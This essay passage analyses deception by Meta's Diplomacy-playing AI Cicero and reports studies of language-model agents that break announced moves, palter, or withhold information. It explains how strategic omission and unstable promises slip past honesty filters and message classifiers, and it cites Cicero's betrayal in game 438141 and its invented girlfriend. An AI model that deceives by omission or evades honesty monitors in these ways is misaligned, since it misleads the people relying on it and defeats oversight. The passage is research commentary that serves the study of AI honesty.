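- During the first two years of the game, Cicero tries to write to every player at the start of each turn. This covered 25.5% of turns in its games against humans.
- On any turn, Cicero tries to write to a player if its initial plan has either of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking a common opponent. After the first two years, this applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns, although it accounted for less than about 16% of the messages.

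The second rule does depend on Cicero's plan. After the first two years, Cicero always tries to contact a player it intends to support, but no rule makes it contact a player it intends to attack. An ally used to receiving messages could therefore hear less from Cicero on the turn when Cicero stops cooperating. The effect is probably small because the rule produces a minority of messages, and the scheduler may still trigger a message to that ally.

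A player who writes to Cicero first will usually get a reply. Cicero answers unless the scheduler puts the probability of sending nothing more at 75% or higher. On 59 test messages, this threshold matched human annotators 92% of the time on whether to reply. So a worried ally can probably start a conversation about Belgium even if Cicero would not have.

### Whether Cicero copies human silence

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* credits a user of the forum LessWrong with observing that Cicero can hide its intentions by not starting a conversation, or by leaving part of its plan out of one. A stronger version of the argument is that Cicero copied this behaviour from people. Humans who plan to attack Belgium often do not write to the player who holds it, so an agent trained on human messages will not write either.

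The supplement supports this only in part. The scheduler learned from human silence, but it cannot identify which player Cicero is about to attack, so it can only reproduce silences that are predictable from the board and the conversation. One obvious case is two players who have been fighting for several turns and have stopped talking. Another could be a position in which humans typically attack, since they may have gone quiet beforehand. A surprise attack on a trusting ally is much harder to predict, because the recent messages are friendly and people in friendly conversations generally keep writing. The scheduler will then probably have Cicero write as usual, in which case Cicero can conceal the attack only by leaving it out of the message.

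*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* suggests that Cicero may also stay silent because its filters reject every draft. The value filter cannot do this by itself because it always keeps five of the eight drafts. The other filters could, though Cicero can normally draft again.

The evidence better supports the idea that Cicero copied the human habit of talking about something else. None of the models that Bakhtin and colleagues list is meant to choose a safe topic. The dialogue model could have learned the habit from the way the team labelled human messages with intents. To infer what the sender planned, the labelling model took as input all of the sender's conversations up to that point, including those with players other than the message's recipient.

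Suppose a human playing France agrees with Germany to take Belgium from England, then asks England about Sweden. The labelling model's input includes the agreement with Germany, and the question about Sweden does not contradict that agreement, so the label for the question will probably include the attack on Belgium. From examples like this, the dialogue model learns that a player who is about to attack England asks England about Sweden. If France had told England that Belgium was safe, the label would more likely have left out the attack, because the team designed the labels to match what each message claimed. The training data therefore still pairs hostile plans with changes of subject, even though the procedure stops it from pairing them with lies.

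The team's Barents Sea example, in which the model's output revealed a move against Russia to Germany but not to Russia, is consistent with this. The dialogue model generated that output from the given intent, so neither the scheduler nor the value filter is needed to explain it.

### Discretion or deception

Cicero's developers present withholding information as an ordinary part of negotiation. Bakhtin and colleagues write that effective communication in Diplomacy "exercises discretion about the information revealed". Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Noam Brown as saying that "there are situations where the bot will strategically leave out information".

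There is a good case that withholding a plan is not deception. A buyer who does not reveal the highest price she would pay has not deceived the seller, who knows that she has such a price and is keeping it to herself. Diplomacy players likewise know that the others have plans they are not sharing. A duty to announce every attack would be far stricter than a duty not to lie, and few people would accept it in a competitive game. Cicero's concealment is also less deliberate than a human's, because it comes from filters and imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the format of Cicero's intents limited its ability to reveal information strategically, so its planner cannot decide to keep a secret.

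Even so, what the value filter does closely matches the definition of a strategic omission. It omits information by calculation, whether or not the program can intend anything.

The comparison with Rock-Paper-Scissors is also weaker for allies, since nobody in that game lowers their guard because of a friendly conversation. If England has left Belgium lightly defended, Cicero's earlier messages may be part of the reason.

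The filter does not account for this difference, and it tends to withhold more from allies than from enemies. If England already expects an attack and is 90% likely to support Belgium, an admission changes almost nothing, so its value is close to that of the other drafts and the filter does not remove it. If England is unsuspecting, the same admission lowers France's expected score by 0.02 compared with the question about Sweden, almost three times the gap that triggers the filter. A warning changes a player's moves more when that player trusts Cicero, which makes the filter more likely to remove it.

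Goff doubts that the secrecy matters much. He told Vice that Cicero performed better even if it "just straight out said it was attacking when it was attacking". He says he does the same in his own games, because a player who admits to attacks is more believable when promising not to attack. He also thinks that people don't trust what an enemy says about its tactics. If he is right, the model of human play should predict little reaction to an admission, and the value filter should often let it through. His argument applies better to open enemies than to trusting allies, who have more reason to believe what they hear and more to gain from a warning.

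Studies that count deceptive messages will not show whether honesty filters remove deception or hide it. If Cicero takes Belgium without ever having mentioned it to England, Wongkamjan and colleagues have no commitment to compare with Cicero's orders, so they do not count the attack.

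## When silence replaces lying

A ban on false statements can make people reveal the truth even when they are free to say nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed this for sellers who know the quality of their goods. If their result held for negotiating agents, an honesty filter would remove deception, because an agent that avoided discussing an attack would reveal that it planned one. But the result depends on conditions that negotiations often lack.

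### How silence can reveal the truth

Suppose five sellers each offer a used car, and the cars are worth £5,000, £4,000, £3,000, £2,000 and £1,000. Each seller knows what their own car is worth and can prove it at no cost with an inspection report, which they can withhold but not fake. Buyers know the five values but not which seller has which car, so they pay the average value of the cars that could still be on offer.

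If nobody shows a report, every car sells for £3,000. The owners of the two best cars can get more by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining cars are worth less on average, which gives the owner of the next-best car a reason to disclose.

| Cars without a report | Price of such a car | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | £3,000 | Owners of the £5,000 and £4,000 cars |
| £3,000, £2,000, £1,000 | £2,000 | Owner of the £3,000 car |
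| £2,000, £1,000 | £1,500 | Owner of the £2,000 car |
| £1,000 | £1,000 | Nobody |

In the end, buyers assume the worst of any seller without a report, and they are right to. Economists call this process unravelling.

### Where the argument breaks down

The chain breaks if buyers are credulous. Suppose they read nothing into a missing report and pay £3,000 for any car without one. The owners of the £2,000 and £1,000 cars then stay silent and overcharge without saying anything false. The chain can also break when only some buyers are credulous. If half are, and the other half correctly value a car without a report at £1,500, the owner of the £2,000 car can expect £2,250 by staying silent.

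Real sellers keep quiet when nobody asks. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which people negotiated over a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask a direct question never learned of the fault. When buyers did ask, sellers were far more likely to admit it, though some lied instead.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers sellers who may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the sellers have never had their car inspected and cannot prove this, so a missing report may have an innocent explanation. Buyers will pay about £2,570 for a car without a report, because most such cars are uninspected and worth £3,000 on average, while the rest belong to owners who are hiding a bad result. Sellers with reports of £3,000 or more disclose them. Those with reports of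 £2,000 or £1,000 withhold them, and buyers cannot distinguish these sellers from those who have no report.

France cannot prove to England that it won't attack next turn. It can say it will leave England alone whether or not it means to, and England cannot check the claim until both have submitted their orders. A peaceful player therefore gains little by stating its intentions, and England can infer little from silence.

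A reliable honesty filter could in principle supply the missing proof. If England knew that France could not misstate its plans, a promise of peace would work like an inspection report, and avoiding the question would look like an admission. But England would have to know about the filter, trust it, and believe that France would not change its plan afterwards. Cicero's league opponents did not know that they were playing an AI. Much like Dye's buyers, they also could not tell why a message was missing, because Cicero's filters blocked many harmless drafts as well as the warnings that its value filter withheld.

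### Paltering in human negotiations

A speaker who cannot lie can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell, which is known as paltering. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. In some or most of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered and 57% said they let a counterpart's mistaken belief stand, but only 21% admitted to lying that often. Nearly a third considered their paltering honest, whereas 5% thought the same of their lies.

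The survey's data call for some caution because Harvard investigated one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, over alleged data falsification in other papers. She denies the allegations. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, which records where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors report that she helped collect the data for this survey but not for the paper's other studies. The fourth does not know. Todd Rogers has posted the survey data online.

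In one of the other studies, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. All participants could tell the truth, which gave them a 30% chance of a sale and a $1 bonus. One group could instead claim that the car had never had problems, with an 80% chance of a sale. The other group could reply, truthfully, that it had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before, with a 60% chance. In the first group 55% lied, and in the second 71% paltered, even though paltering paid less than lying.

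This comparison resembles the effect of an honesty filter, because the second group could not lie but could mislead the buyer with a true statement. More of them misled the buyer (71%, against 55% in the lying group), but their deception had lower odds of producing a sale (60%, against 80%). Deception therefore led to a sale in 43% of cases in the paltering group and 44% in the lying group. The close match is partly an accident of the design, because the researchers chose the odds of a sale, but it illustrates how a rule could eliminate every lie and leave the number of deceived buyers almost unchanged.

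In a face-to-face experiment, eighty students played sellers and questioned buyers who told the truth, lied or paltered. The buyers were played by the researchers' confederates. Rogers and colleagues report that both forms of deception helped the buyers claim more value. According to the psychology writer Alex Fradera, when the students learned that the buyer had commercial plans and a big budget, they judged paltering as harshly as lying and were reluctant to do business again with either kind of deceiver.

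A direct question therefore protects better against silence than against paltering, since the speaker can answer with a palter. Asking does raise the reputational stakes. In another of the experiments, participants judged palters that answered a question less ethical than volunteered ones.

### Agents that must announce a move

Researchers can record a language-model agent's plan before it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in repeated games with three stages per round. Each agent first wrote a private plan covering its intended move and its announcement. The agents then announced their moves in turn, and each could read the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent privately chose its actual move. After seeing the results, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings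 went into the next round's planning prompt.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five agents. They ran each of 126 set-ups 20 times, with ten rounds per run, which gives about 126,000 agent-rounds. All five agents used the same model in 18 set-ups, while one or two used a different model from the rest in the other 108.

The researchers labelled broken announcements by comparing moves, so no one had to interpret the messages. An agent broke its announcement if its final move differed from the announced one. The researchers called the break premeditated if the announcement had also differed from the agent's private plan. In games with more than two possible moves, the plan, the announcement and the final move can all differ. The paper's text does not count these cases as premeditated, but its formula does.

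The table below shows the results for single-model groups. Each cell gives the share of announcements broken, followed in brackets by the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | Rule that creates the temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, whatever they order | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
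| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Fish stocks collapse if the total catch is too large | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | At least one player must accept a cost for the rest | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | Everyone shares the pool, including those who give nothing | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
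| Weakest Link | The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In the three cases with the most broken announcements, nearly all the breaks were premeditated. The paper's introduction makes the same claim about GPT-5.2 in El Farol, but its detailed results put the premeditated share at about a third. No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude never broke its word in Weakest Link but broke it in most rounds of the Volunteer's Dilemma.

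Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill evenly. The expensive dish is worth $10 to a diner and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gets $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but a single diner who orders the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one gets $6.80. The GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often. The GPT agents announced cheap orders, then all ordered the expensive dish and earned $2.00 each. The Llama agents announced expensive orders, then placed cheap ones and earned $2.99.

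Changes over time are more informative about whether honesty alters strategy. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents became more honest without changing their strategy. The share of announcements they broke fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then ranged from 12% to 28%. Their average payoff stayed within a cent of $2.00 throughout, which is possible only if almost every order was still for the expensive dish.

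In Public Goods, the same model's broken announcements fell from 100% to 8% over ten rounds, and its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. Under the game's rules, this means the average contribution rose from nothing to about two of the five available tokens, so the agents' behaviour improved along with their announcements. Lying fell sharply in both games, and only the payoffs distinguish the two outcomes. The agents adapted to previous rounds without any filter, so the comparison does not show which outcome a filter would produce.

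Payoffs also help to separate deception from other causes of loss in mixed groups. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents averaged $0.82 a round, against $2.37 for the others. Among four Claude agents it averaged $0.02, against $2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to Llama treating announcements as commitments when the other models do not. This is plausible for the GPT group, where 79% of the GPT agents' announcements were false. In the Claude group only 14% were false, yet the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds. Most of the announcements it read in those rounds must have been true, so it lost money mainly to agents that had truthfully announced their orders.

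### Written plans as evidence of strategy

The finding about premeditation is based on the private plans, which are also text a model wrote. Shi and colleagues accept that a plan may not reflect the computation behind a choice, and they call their measure self-reported premeditation.

The prompts are another reason for caution. The planning prompt told each agent to maximise its outcome, then asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which could suggest to the agent that the two might differ. Later prompts showed the agent its own plan, so an agent that had planned to announce one dish and order another may have done so partly to stay consistent.

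However, this also makes the plan part of how the agent chooses its move. In that respect it resembles Cicero's intent more than an explanation made up afterwards. The plan is weak evidence of what the model would have done without writing anything down, but better evidence of what drives the agent as the researchers built it. Researchers could test how much the agent relies on the plan by replacing it with a different one and checking whether the move changes.

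Plans can also fail to predict deception. Someone monitoring only GPT-5.2's plans in the Volunteer's Dilemma would have caught only about 4% of the cases where it went on to break its announcement. The agents chose their moves after reading what the other four had announced, so many may have backed out once another agent offered to volunteer.

### Agents that can stay silent

Every agent in *When Agents Lie* had to announce a move, so an agent that planned to exploit the others had to either admit it or lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier study by members of the same team, gave agents even less choice because the researchers assigned the announcements. The high rates of planned lying may be due as much to the design of these games as to the models.

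A second 2026 ICML paper, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, gave agents more freedom. It placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources and could write whatever they liked to one another. The prompts presented the agents' goals as a story and never mentioned deception or strategy. The goals were aligned in one version, competing in another, and a mix of both in the third. The three versions produced 6,000 agent-rounds.

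In between 61% and 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception, the agents sent no deceptive message. They carried out their plans by withholding information, although nothing stopped them from lying. A perfect filter on deceptive messages would have blocked nothing in most of these rounds.

Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. The lower rate for competitive agents is weak evidence that competition makes agents more honest, because they also withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources, which left fewer messages to classify. Competitive agents also planned more of their deception, with about four premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. That ratio was roughly reversed among aligned agents.

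The researchers conclude that when agents can stay silent, their planned deception shifts from making false commitments to withholding information. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because its three versions varied the agents' goals and not their freedom to stay silent. The evidence for a shift comes from a comparison with earlier studies, which used other games and models. A more direct test would vary a single agent's incentives and find the payoff at which it switches from lying to omission.

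The 61–93% figure also depends on which silences count as deceptive, since an agent that hides a store of food from a rival may only be keeping a secret. Silence also did not replace lying permanently, since outright fabrication became two to seven times as common from early to late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. Agents may prefer to withhold information when that is enough and lie when it is not. If so, a filter would have more to block in later rounds.

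Other work also finds that agents favour evasion over betrayal. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game declared they would do next turn with what they then did. Agents without permission to lie made dishonest declarations 44% of the time, and agents with permission did so 65% of the time. Most of the increase came from diversion, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Attacks after a promise of peace made up no more than about 2% under any condition.

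Models do not always have the skill to withhold information during a conversation, though. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a game where most players share a secret and one, the chameleon, does not. The informed players must expose the chameleon without giving the secret away. The models could identify the chameleon, but they revealed so much that they won far less often than very simple strategies would have. However, these players had to give hints, and an agent that can avoid the subject has an easier task.

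### Why a message classifier misses withholding

Suppose an agent has searched two valleys for ore. It found none in the north and plenty in the east, and it tells its partner, "The north valley is empty." It could have sent the same sentence if it had found nothing in either valley. A classifier that reads only that sentence must give it the same score in both cases. It can flag both and block many honest messages, or pass both and miss the omission. A more capable classifier would face the same choice, because telling the two cases apart requires a record of what the agent found.

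Showing an annotator more of the conversation does not help if the definition of deception leaves out silence. The annotation prompt in *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, covers three simulation steps at a time, so an annotator could see the agent find the ore and then fail to mention it. But the prompt defines deception as intentionally communicating something that contradicts the agent's own view of the world. The report about the north valley was true, so the annotator would record no deception.

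## Promises that were true when sent

A message can also be true when an agent sends it but mislead the listener later, if the agent changes its plan without saying so. Cicero has many opportunities to do this because, as Bakhtin and colleagues explain, it recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message and plays the most recent one at the end of the turn. Earlier promises do not bind it. If Cicero, playing France, writes "My fleet stays in Brest this turn" and later calculates that the English Channel is a better move, it sends the fleet there.

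Cicero recalculates its plan each time it sends or receives a message. In the league, it sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. A full game had 16 turns with negotiation, so Cicero recalculated its plan about 18 times in a typical five-minute turn. Because sending a message triggers a recalculation, Cicero can abandon a promise before the other player replies.

A negotiator needs some of this flexibility. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero is playing France and has just proposed that France and England stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero puts the probability of an English retreat at 85% and withdraws its own fleet. If England answers that it cannot trust France, Cicero puts the probability of an English attack at about 90% and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh. That attack would not be a betrayal, since England turned the offer down. Cases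 are harder to judge when the other player accepts, relies on the agreement, and then loses territory because Cicero has found a better move.

### What breaking a promise costs

Cicero picks the orders *a* with the highest *u*(*a*) + *λ* ln *τ*(*a*), where *u* is its expected score, *τ* is the probability of the orders given the dialogue, and *λ* is 0.003. The second term therefore determines the penalty for breaking a promise.

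Suppose that after France's promise, the promised orders have a probability of 0.8 and the attack has a probability of 0.01. The penalty for attacking is then 0.003 × ln(0.8/0.01), or about 0.013. Brown and colleagues measure *u* in shares of the final score, so the penalty is 1.3 percentage points, or about 9% of an average player's score. Attacking is worthwhile if it gains France more than that.

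Because the penalty is logarithmic, a much firmer promise is only slightly more expensive to break.

| Probability of the promised orders | Probability of the attack | Cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.028 |

An attack near the end of a game can easily gain more than this. In the scoring example given with the rules of Diplomacy, the leader gains 6.8 percentage points by taking one centre on the final turn, about five times the penalty in the second row.

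A promise can also protect an ally by keeping an attack on that ally off the list of moves that Cicero compares. The program collects up to 60 sets of orders and keeps the 35 that are most probable after the conversation. If the promised orders had a probability of 0.8, an attack with a probability of 0.01 would stay on the list, because at most 20 sets of orders could share the remaining 0.2 with at least 0.01 each. A much less probable attack might be cut. But half of the 60 candidates come from a model that ignores dialogue, so a strong attack can reach the list whatever France has said.

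Bakhtin and colleagues describe the rule as keeping Cicero's move as consistent as possible with its dialogue. That is generous, because *τ* predicts what a human would do after the same conversations, and humans break promises. The team removed suspected lies from the training data of the model that labelled messages with intents, but Brown and colleagues mention no such step for the model behind *τ*. If people who plot with Germany and then reassure England usually attack England, *τ* should be higher for the attack than for the promised move, and the second term would then reward Cicero for breaking its promise.

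The first term doesn't account for promises, because the network that estimates *u* receives no messages as input. Attacking a trusting ally therefore has the same estimated value as attacking an open enemy when the board and the orders are the same. The estimate can reflect how players usually respond to an attack, but not the additional anger of someone who had been promised peace.

### How trust can change the plan

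A sincere promise not to attack can make attacking more attractive. Cicero predicts England's orders from the board and from its conversation with England, so sending a reassuring message changes what Cicero expects England to do. In an invented example where Cicero plays France, keeping the fleet in Brest is worth 0.215 whatever England does. Attacking the Channel is worth 0.24 if England leaves it open and 0.19 if England defends it.

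| | Chance that England defends | Value of attacking | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promise | 60% | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| After the promise | 10% | 0.235 | 0.215 |

At first France does better by staying. It tells England it will stay, and the message passes the correspondence filter because it matches France's plan. Cicero predicts that this promise will lead England to relax its guard, which makes attacking worth 0.020 more than staying. That exceeds the penalty of 0.013, so France attacks, even though it did not lie when it made the promise.

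Cicero does not seem able to choose a reassuring promise in order to make a later attack easier, because its value filter compares drafts on the assumption that France will carry out its current plan, which at that point is to stay in Brest. This supports the view that Cicero does not plan its betrayals through its messages.

However, Cicero changes its plans when it estimates that it will gain from doing so, and it tends to gain most from an attack when the victim trusts it. If the changes were random, they would sometimes do its allies an unexpected favour.

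Once the plan has changed, the correspondence filter should stop Cicero from repeating the promise. But nothing makes Cicero withdraw the original, and the value filter is likely to discard a retraction because it would warn England. France's silence then leaves England with a false belief that France created, which is deception by omission even if the promise was honest. It is not deception if the plan changes too late in the turn for France to send a correction.

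### What the transcripts show

Park and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it had become "an expert liar". They consider a commitment honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. They report that Cicero violated both conditions.

Park and colleagues' main example of a promise that Cicero never meant to keep comes from game 438141, in which it played France. Cicero agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have simply changed its mind about defending England, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise.

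Their other examples are agreements that Cicero may have meant when it made them. Playing France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England together. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then attack Austria.

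The reply to Russia is poor evidence that Cicero changed its mind, even though it sounds that way. Cicero's intents contain orders but no reasons, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its ability to explain its actions. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, or the language model may equally have written the kind of excuse that human players give.

Park and colleagues also include Cicero's invented girlfriend. That claim involved no promise or planned move, so replanning neither explains nor excuses it, the correspondence filter had nothing to check, and tying Cicero more closely to its promises would not have prevented it. Brown and colleagues attribute such inventions to training data full of personal chat, for which the program has no facts to draw on.

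Seeming human mattered in the game. Brown and colleagues did not tell players about the AI, partly because they expected people to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. A reply that made Cicero seem human could therefore have helped it strategically, although nothing in the design suggests that Cicero chose the reply for that reason.

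These cases show that Cicero misled people in ways its developers' paper did not report, but they don't show how often, because Park and colleagues selected examples rather than calculating the share of promises that Cicero broke. Measuring that share requires systematically comparing promises with moves, which Wongkamjan and colleagues later attempted.

### Whether Cicero changed its mind

Meta's researchers had answered the general accusation before the audit appeared, in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022. Posting as MetaAI_Official, the team conceded that Cicero does not always do what it has discussed with a player, because it may change its mind, but said that "it does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff wrote in the same session that Cicero had only ever "lied" by accident, that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them",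 and that it then genuinely changed its plan. Park and colleagues quote a stronger claim by Mike Lewis, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab".

Goff's comment carries some weight because he describes looking "under the hood", which suggests the team could compare messages with plans during games. But it is a general impression, and the Reddit answers do not address the promise to England in game 438141.

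Critics in online discussions reply that an intention has to last for some time to count as one. Someone who agrees to share a flat, then backs out after an unexpected job offer in another city, has changed their mind. If they switched between yes and no every few seconds, their agreement would mean little, even if it was sincere each time. These critics also expect someone who changes plans to tell the people affected, which Cicero did not do. They see little sense in excusing the promise to England by supposing that Cicero changed plans between messages.

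The reply is a persuasive account of what people want from a promise, but a weaker account of what happened inside Cicero. An explanation that would be absurd for a human can be correct for a program that recalculates its plan after every message. Cicero could have planned to help Germany, switched to helping England while they talked, and switched back when England's trust made the attack more valuable. Park and colleagues therefore rule out a change of mind too quickly.

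Another argument, which is partly right, is that a competent planner must already have considered the betrayal when it made the promise. If the attack was among the 35 sets of orders, the planner had estimated its value and rated another set slightly higher. Cicero can also prepare for later attacks less directly. Its value estimates come from games between copies of itself, and those copies presumably took territory from neighbours who left it undefended. Positions beside an exposed neighbour would then have a high estimated value, and Cicero could move towards them without representing a plan to betray anyone.

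Some participants in these discussions suggest that training can favour agents that are too optimistic about their own future behaviour. Such an agent would sincerely promise more than it delivers, and its sincerity would make the promises more convincing. This explanation fits Cicero poorly, because Cicero's language model learned by imitating people, and its self-play training contained no dialogue and so could not have rewarded convincing promises. The argument would apply better to an agent that learned to negotiate by trial and error and was rewarded for the final outcome.

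The disagreement is partly about the definition of deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. This definition does not require an AI to have beliefs or goals, and a pattern of sincere but unreliable promises might meet it. But when they call the promise to England "premeditated", they also make a claim about what Cicero planned when it sent the message, which the transcript alone cannot prove.

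### The record that would settle the case

A record of Cicero's intents when it sent each message would settle much of the dispute. At least three explanations fit the messages in game 438141, and each implies a different record of intents.

| Explanation | Plan when Cicero first wrote to Germany | Plan when it made the promise to England | Plan when it wrote to Germany again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero changed its mind twice | Help Germany | Help England | Help Germany |
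| The promise contradicted the plan and passed the filter | Help Germany | Help Germany | Help Germany |
| The promise concerned something outside the plan | Help Germany | Orders that do not settle whether it would defend England | Help Germany |

The developers' defence would hold for this case if the record showed two changes of mind. If it showed a constant plan to help Germany, the promise was false when Cicero sent it. It is quite possible that the correspondence filter let a false promise through, since it missed about a third of the contradictions in the team's own test. The filter could also have missed the promise because it was conditional. An intent only lists orders, so it cannot express what France would do if somebody else invaded the North Sea.

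Even if Cicero had planned to help Germany throughout, that would not prove it had designed the lie, because its planner selects orders and does not choose what to say about them. The language model might have made an error, or it might have copied the way humans reassure players they are about to attack. Researchers could test which explanation is more likely by generating many messages from the same intent and conversation. If the messages often reassured England, the model had probably learned to do so as a habit.

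Cicero's last message to Germany, which mentioned that England believed it had France's support, is also inconclusive. It looks like a conspirator reporting success, but the language model takes all of France's conversations as input, so it could describe England's belief even if creating that belief was never part of the plan.

Meta released the project's code, game data in JSON format and visualisations of Cicero's games, according to the repository's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The data include conversations only with players who consented to publication. Model weights are available to people who request a password. The README does not mention the intents behind individual messages, and it is unconfirmed whether the game files contain them.

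If they do not, researchers could try to reconstruct the intents by running the released models on the game up to each message. The planner samples moves at random, so a single run might not reproduce what happened in the league, but repeated runs would show how often Cicero planned to help England when it promised to. Missing conversations could distort the result, because a message from a player who withheld consent might have changed the plan. The two conversations most relevant to the England promise appear to be available, since Park and colleagues quote from both.

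### Harm without a lie

If the developers are right, Cicero is sincere but has no stable commitments. England would be little better off with such an ally than with a liar. Its decision whether to leave the Channel open should depend on how likely the French fleet is to stay away when the orders take effect. A liar and a sincere agent that both break three promises in ten, at equally damaging moments, do England the same harm.

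A check at the time of sending can catch the liar, because its message contradicts its plan, but the same check passes every promise from the sincere agent. An honesty filter could therefore eliminate lies and still leave England just as exposed to broken commitments. A more accurate filter would not help, because the sincere agent's promise still matches its plan when the filter runs.

Testing old promises again whenever the plan changes would help. If France had to tell England that its fleet might no longer stay in Brest, England could defend the Channel, and the attack might lose its value. Such warnings would also answer a fair objection to the standard that Park and colleagues set, which is that people don't usually expect each other to keep every promise whatever happens. A change of plan does much less harm when the other side hears about it in time. The warning would have to come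 early enough for England to change its orders, so Cicero could not go on replanning until the last second.

Developers could instead discourage broken promises by raising *λ*. With probabilities of 0.8 for the promised orders and 0.01 for the attack, *λ* would have to be about 0.016, roughly five times its actual value, to outweigh a last-turn gain of 6.8 percentage points. But *τ* measures how likely a human would be to play a move, not whether the move keeps a promise. A larger *λ* would also make Cicero copy human mistakes more closely, and make it more likely to betray its allies where people usually do. A penalty that protected England would need a separate record of France's promises.

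## What honesty costs in playing strength

Holding Cicero to its promises would protect its allies but might make Cicero play worse. Developers are unlikely to keep a filter that makes an agent lose games. The effect on playing strength is also evidence of whether a filter removes deception or hides it. If an agent does better by deceiving its partners, a filter that stops the deception should worsen its results, unless honesty brings some other benefit. A filter that doesn't worsen results may therefore have left the useful deception in place.

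Enforcing honesty can weaken an agent's play in three ways. The agent may leak its plans, as when England asks France about its fleet, France admits it plans to attack, and England defends the Channel. The agent also gives up bluffs, such as scaring Italy away by claiming an alliance that doesn't exist. And a filter can block useful messages by mistake, so that Germany never receives France's genuine proposal for a joint attack. But honesty can also help, because players who believe France are more likely to support it. A final score combines all these effects.

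### Cicero against players who knew about it

Cicero scored about twice as much as its human opponents in the league. To find out how much of that strength came from communication, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four humans and with Cicero playing the remaining countries. The humans came from Diplomacy forums, received at least $70 a game and knew that they would face a computer. Games typically ended after 14 movement turns of ten minutes each.

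The players also supplied information that ordinary game records lack. Before negotiating each turn, they entered their planned moves, which gave the researchers a human counterpart to Cicero's intents. They labelled each message they sent as truthful, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as truthful or a lie.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance, so the win count overstates its advantage. It also averaged more supply centres than the humans did, whichever country it played. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9), which Wongkamjan and colleagues say needs careful coordination of fleets and armies.

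### Broken promises and suspected lies

The researchers built an automatic detector for broken commitments. It parses each message into a structured description of the moves mentioned, which can be compared with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
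| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure Cicero was more reliable than the humans. But it also sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for a human. Counted per player in each game, the same flags are nearly equal, at 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for a human. This count may matter more to an ally, who loses territory when a promise is broken, no matter how many harmless messages were also sent.

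The human players did not see Cicero as reliable. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other humans. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

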